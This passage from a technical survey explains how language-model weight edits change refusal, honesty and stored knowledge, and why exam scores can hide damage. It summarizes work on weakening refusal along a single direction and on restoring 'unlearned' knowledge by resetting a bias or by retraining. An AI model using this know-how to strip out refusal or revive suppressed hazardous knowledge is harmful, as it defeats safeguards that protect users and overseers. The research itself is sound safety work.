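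Neither edit in the table changes the model's stored knowledge, since both change only the score of "Sorry" and leave the candidate answers in the same order. A test that counts correct answers would still record a lost fact in the second row, and perhaps a gained one in the third if the guess was right. To damage knowledge, an edit has to change the scores of competing answers by different amounts. If u also lowered "Paris" by 3 points and left "Lyon" unchanged, the leak would lower "Paris" by 0.6, and the model would switch to "Lyon" wherever "Paris" had led by less than 0.6.

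The developer can stop this leak by choosing v = (1, −0.2). Now v·h is still 1, but v·f = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the edit no longer affects the capital question. However, "Sorry" now loses 0.8 on a question that switches on only the second neuron, (0, 1), which the first version of the edit left unchanged. With two neurons, no v can leave both questions unchanged and still affect the harmful request. With the 8,960 neurons per layer of the small mathematics model, an edit could in principle leave up to 8,959 independent inputs unchanged.

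The cost also rises with the overlap. If the fact's activations were (1, 0.1), almost parallel to the harmful request, v would have to be (1, −10), and other inputs could receive ten times the intended change. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, proved a general version of this. If two features have directions with cosine ρ, any linear map that keeps one exactly and erases the other must amplify some input by a factor of at least

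1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The factor is only 1.02 for a cosine of 0.2, but 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear map can change one behaviour and leave the other alone.

### Editing along unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, turned the correction to v into a general method for replacing facts. Earlier methods such as MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, trade off fitting the new facts against disturbing old ones. AlphaEdit requires every edit to preserve the old facts.

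The method first collects the activations that reach W on facts it should preserve. These come from 100,000 facts taken at random from Wikipedia, and they form the columns of a matrix K₀. The next step is to find directions that these activations hardly use. To do so, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, each of which is a direction with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the preserved inputs use it. They keep the directions with eigenvalues near zero and build from them a projector, P, which deletes everything else from a vector. Whatever change Δ an editing method proposes, they apply ΔP instead. Since PK₀ = 0,

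(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the matrix gives the same output as before on every preserved input. In the two-neuron example, with the capital question as the only preserved input, P turns (1, 0) into (0.96, −0.19). That is the developer's corrected v, shortened by 4%.

Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, each replacing a true fact with a false one. The edited model preferred the new fact to the old one 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the AlphaEdit experiment and got 99.3%.

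In the same tests, the protection didn't fully cover neighbouring facts, meaning facts about the same property of a closely related subject. The model's score on questions about these facts should have stayed the same, but it fell from 89% to 68%. (MEMIT did worse, at 52%.) Neighbouring questions probably produce activations much like those of the edited facts, and the Wikipedia sample may not have covered them. On a second benchmark, the unrelated questions come from outside the edited topic, and the score on them didn't fall.

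### Where the guarantee stops

The equation above is guaranteed only for the inputs in the sample. A sample of encyclopedia facts contains no requests for dangerous chemistry, so it does not protect refusal. Similarly, if a researcher wanted to edit refusal and preserve knowledge, the guarantee would cover only the facts in the sample.

It is approximate even on the sample, because a hundred thousand activation vectors will use every direction at least a little. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01.

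The equation also applies only to the edited matrix, which acts on each token's activations separately. If the edit changes the matrix's output at a token the sample didn't cover, attention in later layers can carry that change to a token the sample did cover. The final answer can then change even though the matrix's output at the covered token is the same as before.

AlphaEdit protects earlier edits even less. It penalizes a new edit for disturbing them but doesn't forbid it, and each batch of edits has to fit into the same set of unused directions. Suresh and Hariharan edited four models well past the 3,000 edits of the original experiments. After 2,000 edits, all four preferred the new facts at least 97% of the time. After 5,000, they did so 48–49% of the time, which is about chance. After 10,000, two of the models were still at that level, but Llama3-8B had risen back to 69% and GPT-J,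 an older open model, to 98%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may fill up the unused directions, which would explain the fall but not the recovery, and they leave open whether the recovery is real.

Llama3-8B's other abilities declined too. By 10,000 edits, its score had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Guessing would score higher on BoolQ. The edited model was probably producing unusable text or giving nearly the same answer every time, so these scores are a poor measure of how many facts it had lost.

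XSTest measures refusal with unsafe prompts that a model should decline and harmless prompts that merely sound alarming. Llama3-8B's score held steady for about 5,000 edits to facts and then fell sharply, though none of the edits targeted refusal. The edits may have damaged refusal, but the score could also have fallen because the edited models often wrote incoherent text, which is neither a proper refusal nor an answer. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't establish whether the edits or a fault in the released code caused the incoherence.

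The method also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. After 2,000 edits, they gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one less than half the time, compared with 99.8% of the time for Qwen2.5. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks AlphaEdit's assumptions. That would explain why edits fail. It explains damage to other facts less well, because if an edit leaves an output unchanged, the rescaled output is unchanged too.

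### Neurons with more than one job

Two inputs overlap when they activate the same neurons. If activations can't be negative, as in the older design described in the first section, every shared neuron adds to the overlap. In that case, an edit that uses the target's own activations as v also affects every input that shares a neuron with the target. Current models allow negative activations, so the contributions of different shared neurons can cancel.

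*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two terms that researchers often conflate. Polysemanticity is the observation that many neurons activate for several unrelated concepts. Superposition is one explanation for it, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. This works because most features are absent from any given text, so they seldom interfere with each other.

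Under superposition, no edit can affect only its target, because the features use up every direction, but the side effects would be small. Two random directions among 8,960 neurons typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so an edit that adds 4 points to "Sorry" on its target would add or subtract about 0.04 on an unrelated input of the same size. One such change is harmless, but if 2,000 edits each push the score up or down at random, the total change typically reaches 1.9, which is enough to overturn the best-known capital in the table. This estimate is probably too low, because real activations are far from random and share directions much more often.

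Researchers disagree about how much superposition real models contain. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the evidence for it. His main case is InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He attributes this to the model's architecture, and reports that after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. In the companion study of a language model, Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single function or one that far outweighs the rest, although some have several. Their descriptions of individual neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would switch on in a passage, when the alternative was random text.

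In weight editing, a neuron with a clear function may still have more than one use. The neuron that adds "John", for example, does so for both the password cracker and the Gospel author.

An edit that involves a second neuron can still separate the two facts. If the "John" neuron is on for both facts and another neuron is on only for the Gospel, the activations are (1, 0) for the password cracker and (1, 1) for the Gospel. Choosing v = (1, −1) gives 1 for the first and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second, so the edit changes one fact and leaves the other alone. Editing only a shared neuron affects both facts, but a combination of neurons can separate any two facts whose activations differ somewhere. Finding that combination requires knowing which other inputs activate the same neurons, and nobody has a full list of these for a large model.

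### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used causal tracing, which disrupts the model's processing of a subject such as the Eiffel Tower and then restores internal states one at a time to see which of them brings back the right answer. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had the strongest effect. ROME then edits one of those blocks. In its simplest form, which Suresh and Hariharan give, the edit is

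Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

where k₁ is the activation vector for the subject and v₁ is the output that would make the model state the new fact. This is the rank-one edit again. The first factor is the difference between the output the editor wants and the current one, and k₁ takes the place of v, so the edit leaks onto any input whose activations overlap with those of the subject. (The full version of ROME tilts the edit away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily, which reduces the leaks.)

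In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the strength of causal tracing effects in a layer and the success of edits there. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success much better than the tracing result did. ROME had seemed to show that a researcher could find where a model stores a fact and change it there. But if causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

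An edit can work by adding a stronger signal for another answer, so its success doesn't show that the editor found where the fact is stored. Suppose three separate neurons each add 2 points to "Paris", giving it 6 against 3 for "Rome". Switching off one neuron leaves "Paris" ahead by 4 to 3, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the neuron has nothing to do with the fact. Adding 5 points to "Rome" at any point in the computation makes the model answer "Rome", even though all three neurons still contribute to "Paris".

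In a recent Anthropic Fellows study, Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, and that the neurons on these paths generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so an edit in one layer can add to or counteract a contribution from another. This may partly explain why edits work in layers where tracing finds little.

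It also makes removing a fact harder than changing an answer, because a single strong enough edit can change the answer, while removal requires finding every path to the fact. Neurons that represent related concepts are probably used for related facts as well, so disabling them all would likely damage those facts too.

### Hiding one of two features

In a large model, nobody knows the complete set of features, so it is hard to tell whether an edit removed one. Samanta and colleagues avoided this problem by building tiny networks in which they knew every feature. Each network compresses 16 numbers to 4, then estimates the original 16 from those 4. Each input number represents one feature and is usually zero, which means the feature is absent. The network computes a score for each feature, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero.

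The researchers placed two features, A and B, at opposite ends of the same line in the compressed space, then tried to stop the network from detecting B. After they deleted the line, the B output no longer distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. Its detection score fell from 0.85 to 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because A shared the line, the deletion inevitably affected A too, and the error on A more than doubled.

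Training only the output side of the network also reduced detection of B to chance without changing the error on A, so the two behaviours were perfectly separable. But the network still had its knowledge of B. When the researchers restored B's old bias, a single number, the detection score rose from 0.50 to 0.82. With a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the network caught 37% of the inputs that contained B. This was well short of a full recovery, but it would not have been possible if the network had lost B.

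Lowering the bias can hide the difference between two cases without removing it. Suppose that, with a bias of zero, the score is 0.5 when B is present and −0.5 when only A is. Suppression lowers the bias to −1, which changes the scores to −0.5 and −1.5. Both are negative, so the network outputs zero in both cases. Returning the bias to zero restores the output of 0.5 for B, while A alone still produces zero.

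Samanta and colleagues also tried a repair that removed the cut-off and used the size of the score, ignoring its sign. The B output grew, but with the numbers above it would be 0.5 for B and 1.5 for A, when it should be higher for B. Across 100 networks, the detection score with this repair was 0.16, far below chance. Someone who tested it only on inputs containing B would have concluded that the knowledge was back. Similarly, when a language model starts answering again after an edit, a test has to check that the answers are right and include questions on which the recovered answer would be wrong.

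The result changed when the input side of the network could also learn during suppression. B's contribution to the compressed numbers then shrank from 0.2 to 0.002, and restoring the bias did nothing. A linear probe found almost no trace of B either. But B was still faintly present, because a more flexible classifier, built from decision trees, scored 0.72, down from 0.93 before suppression. Its score fell to chance only when the researchers added a little random noise to the compressed numbers.

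The cause was unexpected. Training on B's own output was not what made B fade. When the researchers trained the network only on the other 15 outputs, B's contribution shrank just as much. When they did the same but kept B out of the inputs, it didn't shrink at all. B was getting in the way of the other features, so the network reduced it to reconstruct them better. Under simplifying assumptions, the error on the other outputs is

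L(e) = L(0) + (σ²/n) eᵀHe

where e is the vector that B adds to the compressed numbers, σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training shrinks e in the directions where H is positive and leaves it alone where H is zero. Any part of B that doesn't disturb the other outputs stays in place, however long the training lasts.

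Networks can also learn to place two features on the same line. When networks learned their own layout, A and B pointed in nearly opposite directions in 5% of runs if they occurred independently, and in 48% if they never occurred together. (The second setting also made each feature slightly rarer.) Refusing and answering rarely occur together either, so they might share a line in a language model, but a network with 16 features is weak evidence for that.

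### Erased clauses that return

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of network whose knowledge is visible in its weights. The network learns a logical formula made up of clauses, each of which stands for one piece of knowledge. It should answer yes if every variable in at least one clause is true. A typical formula has four clauses of four variables each. After training, some neurons detect particular clauses and others cancel false positives, so researchers can read the clauses off the weights.

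Kodama and colleagues used three methods to erase one clause, choosing settings so that the network never detected the erased clause but still recognized the others. Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to detect the clause better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only data without the clause. Kodama and colleagues then trained each network further and counted how many passes through the data it needed to detect the clause 80% of the time, up to a limit of 60 passes.

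| Method | Weights for the clauses | Further training on the erased clause | Further training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Almost the same as before | Returned in every run, typically after 7 passes | Returned in 46% of runs, typically after 37 passes |
| Task vector | Almost the same as before | Returned in every run, typically after 10 passes | Returned in 83% of runs, typically after 14 passes |
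| Distillation | Unrelated to the old ones | Returned in every run, typically after 17 passes | Never returned |

The last column is striking because the clauses in these formulas had no variables in common, so the additional training contained nothing from which a network could have learned the missing clause. The network must have kept the clause in some form. Distillation is a useful comparison because the new network had never learned the clause. It needed the most passes to learn it, as we would expect from the relearning test in the previous section.

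Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the erased clause's return. The erasure might be so shallow that any small disturbance undoes it, or training on the other clauses might push the weights back toward their values before the erasure. They compared the direction of the weight changes during recovery with the direction that would reverse the erasure, and the two matched almost perfectly, which random drift would not produce. Since the clauses share neurons, the most likely explanation is that erasing one slightly disturbed the others, and repairing the others also restored the erased one.

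The researchers chose the settings that best preserved the other clauses, which may have made this result more likely. Those settings favoured small changes to the weights, and small changes are easier to reverse. Developers of language models likewise want an unlearning method that leaves everything else alone, but a method that barely changes the weights may only hide the knowledge. Distillation did remove the clause, but it required training a new network.

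### From small networks to language models

The rank-one algebra applies to a matrix of any size, and so does the rule that a leak flips an answer only if it exceeds the answer's lead. But a language model has a practically unlimited number of relevant inputs, so researchers can check the overlap only for those they sample. More neurons leave more room for clean edits, but larger models also store more facts, and inneratom-ai found that they use more neurons per token, which suggests that some of that room is taken.

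The single-bias repair can't be applied directly to language models. It relied on a saved copy of the old value, and some models, such as Llama, have no biases on their output scores. Samanta and colleagues tried a similar change in a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, and the probability of the suppressed token rose only from 0.31% to 0.35%. Raising a token's bias always raises its probability, so this rise doesn't show that the network had recovered anything.

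Two other results from the same study are more relevant to large models. In a version of the network with a smooth output function instead of a hard cut-off at zero, suppression made the B output about twenty times smaller, yet its detection score stayed at 0.85. Language models don't cut off their final scores at zero either, so an answer can score far below "Sorry" and still rank above the wrong answers. In a version with an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised detection only to 0.54. Unlearning methods that retrain many layers of a language model are more like this second case, where a simple repair fails. But a failed repair is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, as the decision-tree classifier showed. In Shone and Dunlap's tests on language models, most unlearning methods appeared to hide knowledge too.

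## Edits that change refusal, scored on knowledge tests before and after

Researchers can't list every input that an edit to a large language model might affect, so they test the model after editing it. They count how many harmful and harmless requests it refuses, then compare its exam scores with those of the unedited model. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, comes closest to a test of stored knowledge. GSM8K consists of school maths problems that a model has to work through in writing. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the format of its answer. If refusals change and these scores don't, researchers usually conclude that the edit did not affect the model's abilities.

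### Adding refusal through selected neurons

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to make models refuse harmful requests more often in one category, such as crime, while still answering harmless questions on the same subject. They looked for the neurons involved in refusing, then edited only those neurons' output vectors.

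To find the neurons, Kasliwal and colleagues ran the model twice on each harmful request, once ending with the opening words of a refusal and once with the opening words of a compliant answer. For each neuron, they estimated how much the refusing run's next-token prediction would change if the neuron's contribution were replaced with its contribution from the complying run. They took the top 15 or 20% of neurons as the refusal circuit, meaning the parts of the network that carry out refusal. The output vectors of these neurons make up less than 5% of the model's weights.

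The edit itself uses the weight arithmetic that Fierro and Roger proposed in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. One copy of the model learns to refuse the harmful requests and another learns to comply, but training can change only the selected output vectors. The edited model is then

θ′ = θ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ stands for the original weights, θ⁺ for the refusing copy, θ⁻ for the complying copy, and α for the strength of the edit. Kasliwal and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 to 3. They kept the one that produced the most refusals of harmful requests, as long as the model refused fewer than 10% of harmless ones (15% for health and legal advice).

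The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each row is a separately edited model.

| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4–62%, depending on category | 1% | 63.1 | 84.4 | 73.9 |
| Crime | 42% → 84% | 1% → 3% | 64.1 | 83.2 | 73.0 |
| Hate | 62% → 84% | 1% → 1% | 63.2 | 84.3 | 74.3 |
| Health | 12% → 51% | 1% → 11% | 62.3 | 83.6 | 68.9 |
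| Legal | 4% → 43% | 1% → 6% | 63.5 | 84.0 | 68.9 |
| Sexual | 8% → 64% | 1% → 7% | 62.3 | 83.8 | 65.4 |

MMLU and GSM8K scores hardly changed. IFEval scores fell by as much as 8.5 points, which is less surprising because a refusal is itself a failure to follow an instruction. Across the six models and five categories, the edits worked best for crime, hate and sexual content. They worked less well for health, where one edited model still refused only 14% of harmful requests. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each edit only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

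In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, the crime edit raised MMLU from 53.2 to 54.7. Learning to refuse requests about crime can't teach a model law or anatomy, so something other than added knowledge must have raised the score. The same effect could hide a loss of knowledge worth about 1.5 points.

The edits were less specific than their names suggest. The crime edit separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well but barely distinguished between kinds of harm. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of unsafe requests, it raised Llama's refusals of health requests from 50% to 90% and of legal requests from 65% to 100%. Overlap among the selected neurons helps explain this. On average, 57% of the neurons selected for either of two categories were selected for both, compared with 11% expected for random sets of the same size.

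The choice of neurons made less difference than one might expect. Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit on the neurons with the lowest scores. In Llama, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests across the five categories from 26% to 45%, while editing the selected neurons raised it to 65%. In Gemma-3-4B, the rates were closer, at 65% for the lowest-scoring neurons and 69% for the selected ones. But the model refused 26% of harmless health requests when the lowest-scoring neurons were edited, compared with 10% when the selected ones were.

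Applying the same arithmetic to every neuron's output vector also gave mixed results. For crime, the selection lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests from 15% to 3%, while its refusal rate on harmful requests stayed nearly the same. For sexual content, the selection raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 4% to 7%. As with ROME's edits to facts, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited weights are where the model stores the behaviour.

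### Adding refusal by zeroing rows

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested how well the usual methods identify the important weights in a model. They set whole rows of weight matrices to zero, without retraining the model afterwards. Each row produces one number, and for many of the rows they zeroed, that number feeds a feed-forward neuron, so zeroing the row switches the neuron off.

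The researchers first tested the ranking methods on ordinary text in five models. If a method ranks rows correctly, zeroing the 30% it ranks lowest should do limited damage. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking rows by their average activation led to a perplexity of about 140,000. Combining two attribution methods, which trace how much each row contributes to the output, led to a perplexity of 66. The activation ranking was wrong even though it hardly changed from one sample of text to another.

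Eswar and colleagues then edited four chat models to make them refuse more often. They looked for rows that favoured compliance on harmful requests but not on matched harmless ones, gave lower priority to rows important for processing ordinary text, and zeroed between 0.5% and 15% of all rows. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised refusals of hateful requests from 49% to over 80%. Zeroing the same number of random rows in the same layers lowered the rate to 27%, so the choice of layers alone couldn't explain the increase.

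However, the two attribution methods mostly selected different rows. Only 3–6% of the top-ranked rows in either set were in both, yet editing each set produced refusals. Edits to many different sets of rows seem able to cause refusal, so a set that works need not be the mechanism the model normally uses.

The exam scores were much worse than in the study by Kasliwal and colleagues. The table compares three ways of choosing rows for the edit on hateful requests.

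| Rows zeroed | Share of rows | Hateful requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 49% | 68.0 | 51.0 |
| Chosen by attribution | 2% | 82% | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Chosen by average activation | 0.5% | 12% | 61.6 | 13.5 |
| Chosen at random | 1% | 38% | 55.3 | 7.7 |

The drop in maths scores probably comes from deleting whole rows of weights, since maths suffered whether refusals rose or fell. In the second row of numbers, the model refused more hateful requests and got worse at maths. Choosing weight rows by activation *lowered* refusals and damaged maths even more, and deleting random rows did the most damage. Weights that carry both refusal and maths aren't needed to explain these results, and it's unlikely that a model has to get worse at maths to refuse more hateful requests. Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments, which the next section covers, remove individual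 weights instead.

Part of the gap between the two studies may come from how they ran the tests. Both edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Kasliwal and colleagues showed the model four worked examples before each GSM8K problem, while Eswar and colleagues showed it none. The unedited model scored 84.4 with the examples and 51.0 without them. Without examples to copy, an edited model might more often solve a problem correctly but write the answer in a format the scorer doesn't recognize.

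Medical and legal requests required more drastic edits. Eswar and colleagues zeroed 10% of the rows to get Llama to refuse 74% of harmful medical requests. The model's MMLU score dropped to about 23, slightly below random guessing, and its GSM8K score to zero. The edit broke the model, so its refusals are weak evidence about whether edits can separate refusal from knowledge.

The measured side effects also depend on which harmless requests are tested. After the crime edit, the same Llama model refused under 1% of the harmless requests that Eswar and colleagues had matched to the harmful ones. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose from about 30% to 88%. A developer who checked only the matched requests would have missed this increase.

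### Resisting orders to lie

Lying on request is a useful comparison with refusal because researchers can first check that the model can answer correctly. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, edited models to answer truthfully even when the prompt orders them to lie. An answer counted as honest if it matched the unedited model's answer to the same question asked plainly, and the tests left out factual questions that the unedited model gets wrong. The edit therefore didn't have to add any knowledge, because the model could already give the correct answers.

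The researchers took 25 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and paired an instruction to answer falsely with an instruction to answer truthfully. (For some models they also used true-or-false statements.) They ran the model on both versions and recorded how active each input to each weight matrix was. Apart from a constant factor, the score of a weight W is

|W| × (activity under false instructions − 2.7 × activity under truthful instructions)

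An input with activities of 3 and 1 gives its weights a positive score, since 3 is more than 2.7, while activities of 2 and 1 give a negative score. In each matrix, the researchers shrank, deleted or reversed the sign of the 4% of weights with the highest scores, using whichever edit worked best in validation. Fewer than 1% of the weights had positive scores, and editing only those worked as well as editing the full 4%.

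When told to lie, five models gave honest answers more often, with the average rising from 63% to 85% on the LIARS' BENCH benchmark and from 55% to 79% on the AI Liar benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31% to 88% on LIARS' BENCH. In related tests, random edits that matched the weights' layers and approximate sizes changed the rate of lying by only 0.3 points on average.

The edit also interfered with fiction. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues gave the models 150 legitimate requests for a false statement, such as writing a story character who believes it or playing a role. Llama's compliance fell from 97% to 68% overall and from 98% to 54% in role-play. Three other models lost 8 to 12 points, and the fifth gained slightly. Outright refusals stayed at 3% or below. When an edited model failed to comply, it usually answered but inserted the true fact, so a test that only counts refusals would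 have missed most of the failures.

Fiction probably got worse because the edit weakens obedience to any order to state a falsehood. In one comparison, edits built from prompts about fiction reduced lying by 22 points, compared with 14 for edits built from direct orders to lie. The edit made little difference when a model had an incentive to lie but no order to do so.

General abilities declined somewhat, with IFEval falling by 6.2 points on average and MMLU by 3.4. Llama's MMLU score fell by 8.4. Much of the loss in knowledge appears avoidable. When the researchers chose the settings for every method again, allowing only those that kept MMLU within 2 points of the unedited model on validation questions, their edit still beat the best alternative on LIARS' BENCH by an average of 7.7 points.

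### Weakening refusal

Research on weakening refusal also suggests that refusal can be largely separate from other abilities. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 chat models depended on one direction, and that disabling it had little effect on most capability test scores. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that can each affect refusal independently, so a single direction does not fully explain refusal. This is consistent with the nearly separate sets of rows that Eswar and colleagues found.

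All of these conclusions about separability lean on exam scores before and after the change.

### What an unchanged score proves

Suppose a model answers 65% of 14,000 exam questions correctly, both before and after an edit. The sampling error of such a score is

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 14,000) ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. Another exam of the same length, with questions of the same kind, would usually give a score within 0.8 points of this one. The average is therefore quite precise. But it is only an average, and the individual answers behind it might look like this:

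| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 8,400 | 700 |
| Wrong before the edit | 700 | 4,200 |

The model answered 9,100 questions correctly both before and after the edit, so its score stayed at exactly 65%. But it now misses 700 of the questions it used to get right, about one in thirteen, and gets right 700 that it used to miss. A longer exam wouldn't reveal this, because the losses and gains would still cancel out.

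Comparing the two models question by question does reveal it. This also measures the overall change more precisely, because both models answer the same easy and hard questions. With 1,400 changed answers, the sampling error of the difference is √1,400 ÷ 14,000, or 0.27 points. It would be 0.57 points if each model answered a separate set of questions.

Pairing results by question reveals lost answers only if researchers report losses and gains separately. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared methods by resampling the test questions 2,000 times, keeping each question's results together, and calculating the difference each time. This gives a good range for the overall difference. For the table above, however, it would give a narrow range around zero and would not show the 700 lost answers.

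A model can get a question wrong after an edit without having lost the fact. When the right option scores only slightly higher than another, almost any change to the weights can reverse their order, and some newly right answers are just lucky guesses. Researchers therefore need to compare the targeted edit with random edits of equal size. If the targeted edit turns about 700 right answers wrong and random edits do the same, the targeted edit did no more damage than a random one. If random edits turn only 100 wrong, the targeted edit probably accounts for most of the other 600.

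Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues came close to this comparison. They took MMLU questions that the unedited models answer correctly and asked them again after the edit. Accuracy on these questions fell by an average of 12.9 points, compared with 3.4 points after random edits. The random edits changed somewhat larger weights, so their smaller effect can't be due to a gentler disturbance. Llama fell from 92% to 61%. (It started below 100% because its answers involve some randomness.)

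The overall MMLU loss of 3.4 points looks small next to these figures. Together, the two results would mean that newly wrong answers lowered the models' scores by 7 or 8 points on average, while newly right answers raised them by about 4. This estimate is rough because the researchers used different questions and scoring methods for the two tests. For the overall result, they compared the probabilities of the answer letters. For the questions the models had answered correctly before, they sampled the models' answers, so changes in how a model writes its answer may have added to the losses. Still, the drop is too large to ignore, and the researchers' checks on perplexity and honesty did not detect it.

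The choice of topics also matters. MMLU has about 246 questions per subject. If an edit wiped out one subject, so that the model's score on it fell from 65% to the 25% expected from guessing, the model would lose about 98 correct answers. Its total score would fall by 0.7 points, which is about the size of the changes in the table for Kasliwal and colleagues' edits. Kasliwal and colleagues call their own exams coarse indicators. An edit that makes a model refuse dangerous medical requests needs a test on ordinary medicine, because related knowledge is most at risk, as it was when AlphaEdit replaced facts.

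Some of these topics should not be used to build or tune the edit. Researchers usually try many settings and keep the one that scores best on the tuning questions, but that score is partly luck. Koltcov and colleagues saw this when their AI agent edited and pruned the small mathematics model. All eight final versions met a limit during tuning, but three failed to meet it on new problems. New questions on the same topics guard against this kind of luck. New topics also show whether the edit has side effects in cases its makers did not consider.

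### When the score measures something else

An edit can pass all of these checks and still have a misleading score. For example, the mathematics model's BLEU score on differential equations rose only because the agent's edits changed the model's notation. The reference answers put braces around every subscript and exponent. Before the edits, the model often left them out, so its answers lost points even when they were correct.

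The agent fixed the braces in three separate runs, once by editing two middle layers, once by editing the last layer, and once by editing the stored vectors of two tokens. The improvement held on new problems. Random edits to the same number of weights changed BLEU by less than 0.01, and asking for the reference notation in the prompt didn't raise BLEU. By the previous section's standards, the effect was real and specific.

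To test whether the model's maths had improved, Koltcov and colleagues substituted each answer back into its equation at five points, with random values for the constants. A correct solution passes this check in any notation, and the agent never saw the results. The unedited model solved 81% of new second-order equations, and the three edited versions solved between 76% and 83%.

Making one of the edits 50% stronger widened the gap between BLEU and correctness. On the 50 second-order equations used for tuning, BLEU was still higher than in the unedited model, at 0.54 compared with 0.46, but the share of correct solutions had fallen from 88% to 40%.

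The BLEU score can also stay nearly level while an ability declines. In a separate task, the agent removed 22% of the model's feed-forward neurons. On the same 50 equations, BLEU fell from 0.461 to 0.457, well within the agent's limit, while correct solutions fell from 88% to 72%. Accuracy fell 13 points on one set of new problems and about 3 on another, so the size of the damage is uncertain.

A refusal edit can also make knowledge test scores misleading in either direction, because it may change how a model words its answers or whether it answers. A test of refusal edits therefore needs its own version of the substitution check. One candidate is the ranking measure K, which doesn't require the model to write an answer.

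## What pruning individual weights shows

An exam score shows how one ability changes after an edit. Researchers can learn more by removing chosen weights and checking which abilities fail together and which survive. Neuroscientists have long reasoned this way about brain damage, and worked out early which conclusions such evidence supports.

### Lesions and double dissociations

In 1957, the surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described a man who could no longer form lasting memories after Scoville had removed tissue from both sides of his brain. The man could still remember a number for a short while. Researchers call this pattern, in which damage ruins one ability and spares another, a dissociation. It suggests that the lost ability depended more on the damaged tissue, but that ability may simply have been harder. A tired student, for example, fails at long division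 before failing at counting because division is harder.

A double dissociation rules this explanation out. In 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient with the opposite pattern, who could repeat back only a digit or two but had normal long-term memory. If one patient loses only the first ability and another loses only the second, both losses can't be explained by one ability being harder than the other.

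Being able to remove refusal and knowledge separately doesn't show that they use separate parts of the model. The toy neuron from the first section adds 2.5 points to the score for "Sorry" and 5 to the score for "Paris". Zeroing its output weight for "Sorry" lowers that score from 3.5 to 1 and leaves "Paris" at 5. Zeroing its output weight for "Paris" instead lowers that score from 5 to 0 and leaves "Sorry" at 3.5. This is a perfect double dissociation within a single neuron that serves both outputs. An editor can change either output alone, which is what matters for separability.

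Because a model normally either refuses or answers, an edit that damages its ability to answer may make it refuse more, and an edit that damages refusal will make it answer more. Some of the apparent double dissociation between refusing and answering would therefore occur even in a model with no special organization. To find out whether an edit has damaged the ability to answer, researchers have to test the model with refusal suppressed.

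### Earlier searches for safety neurons

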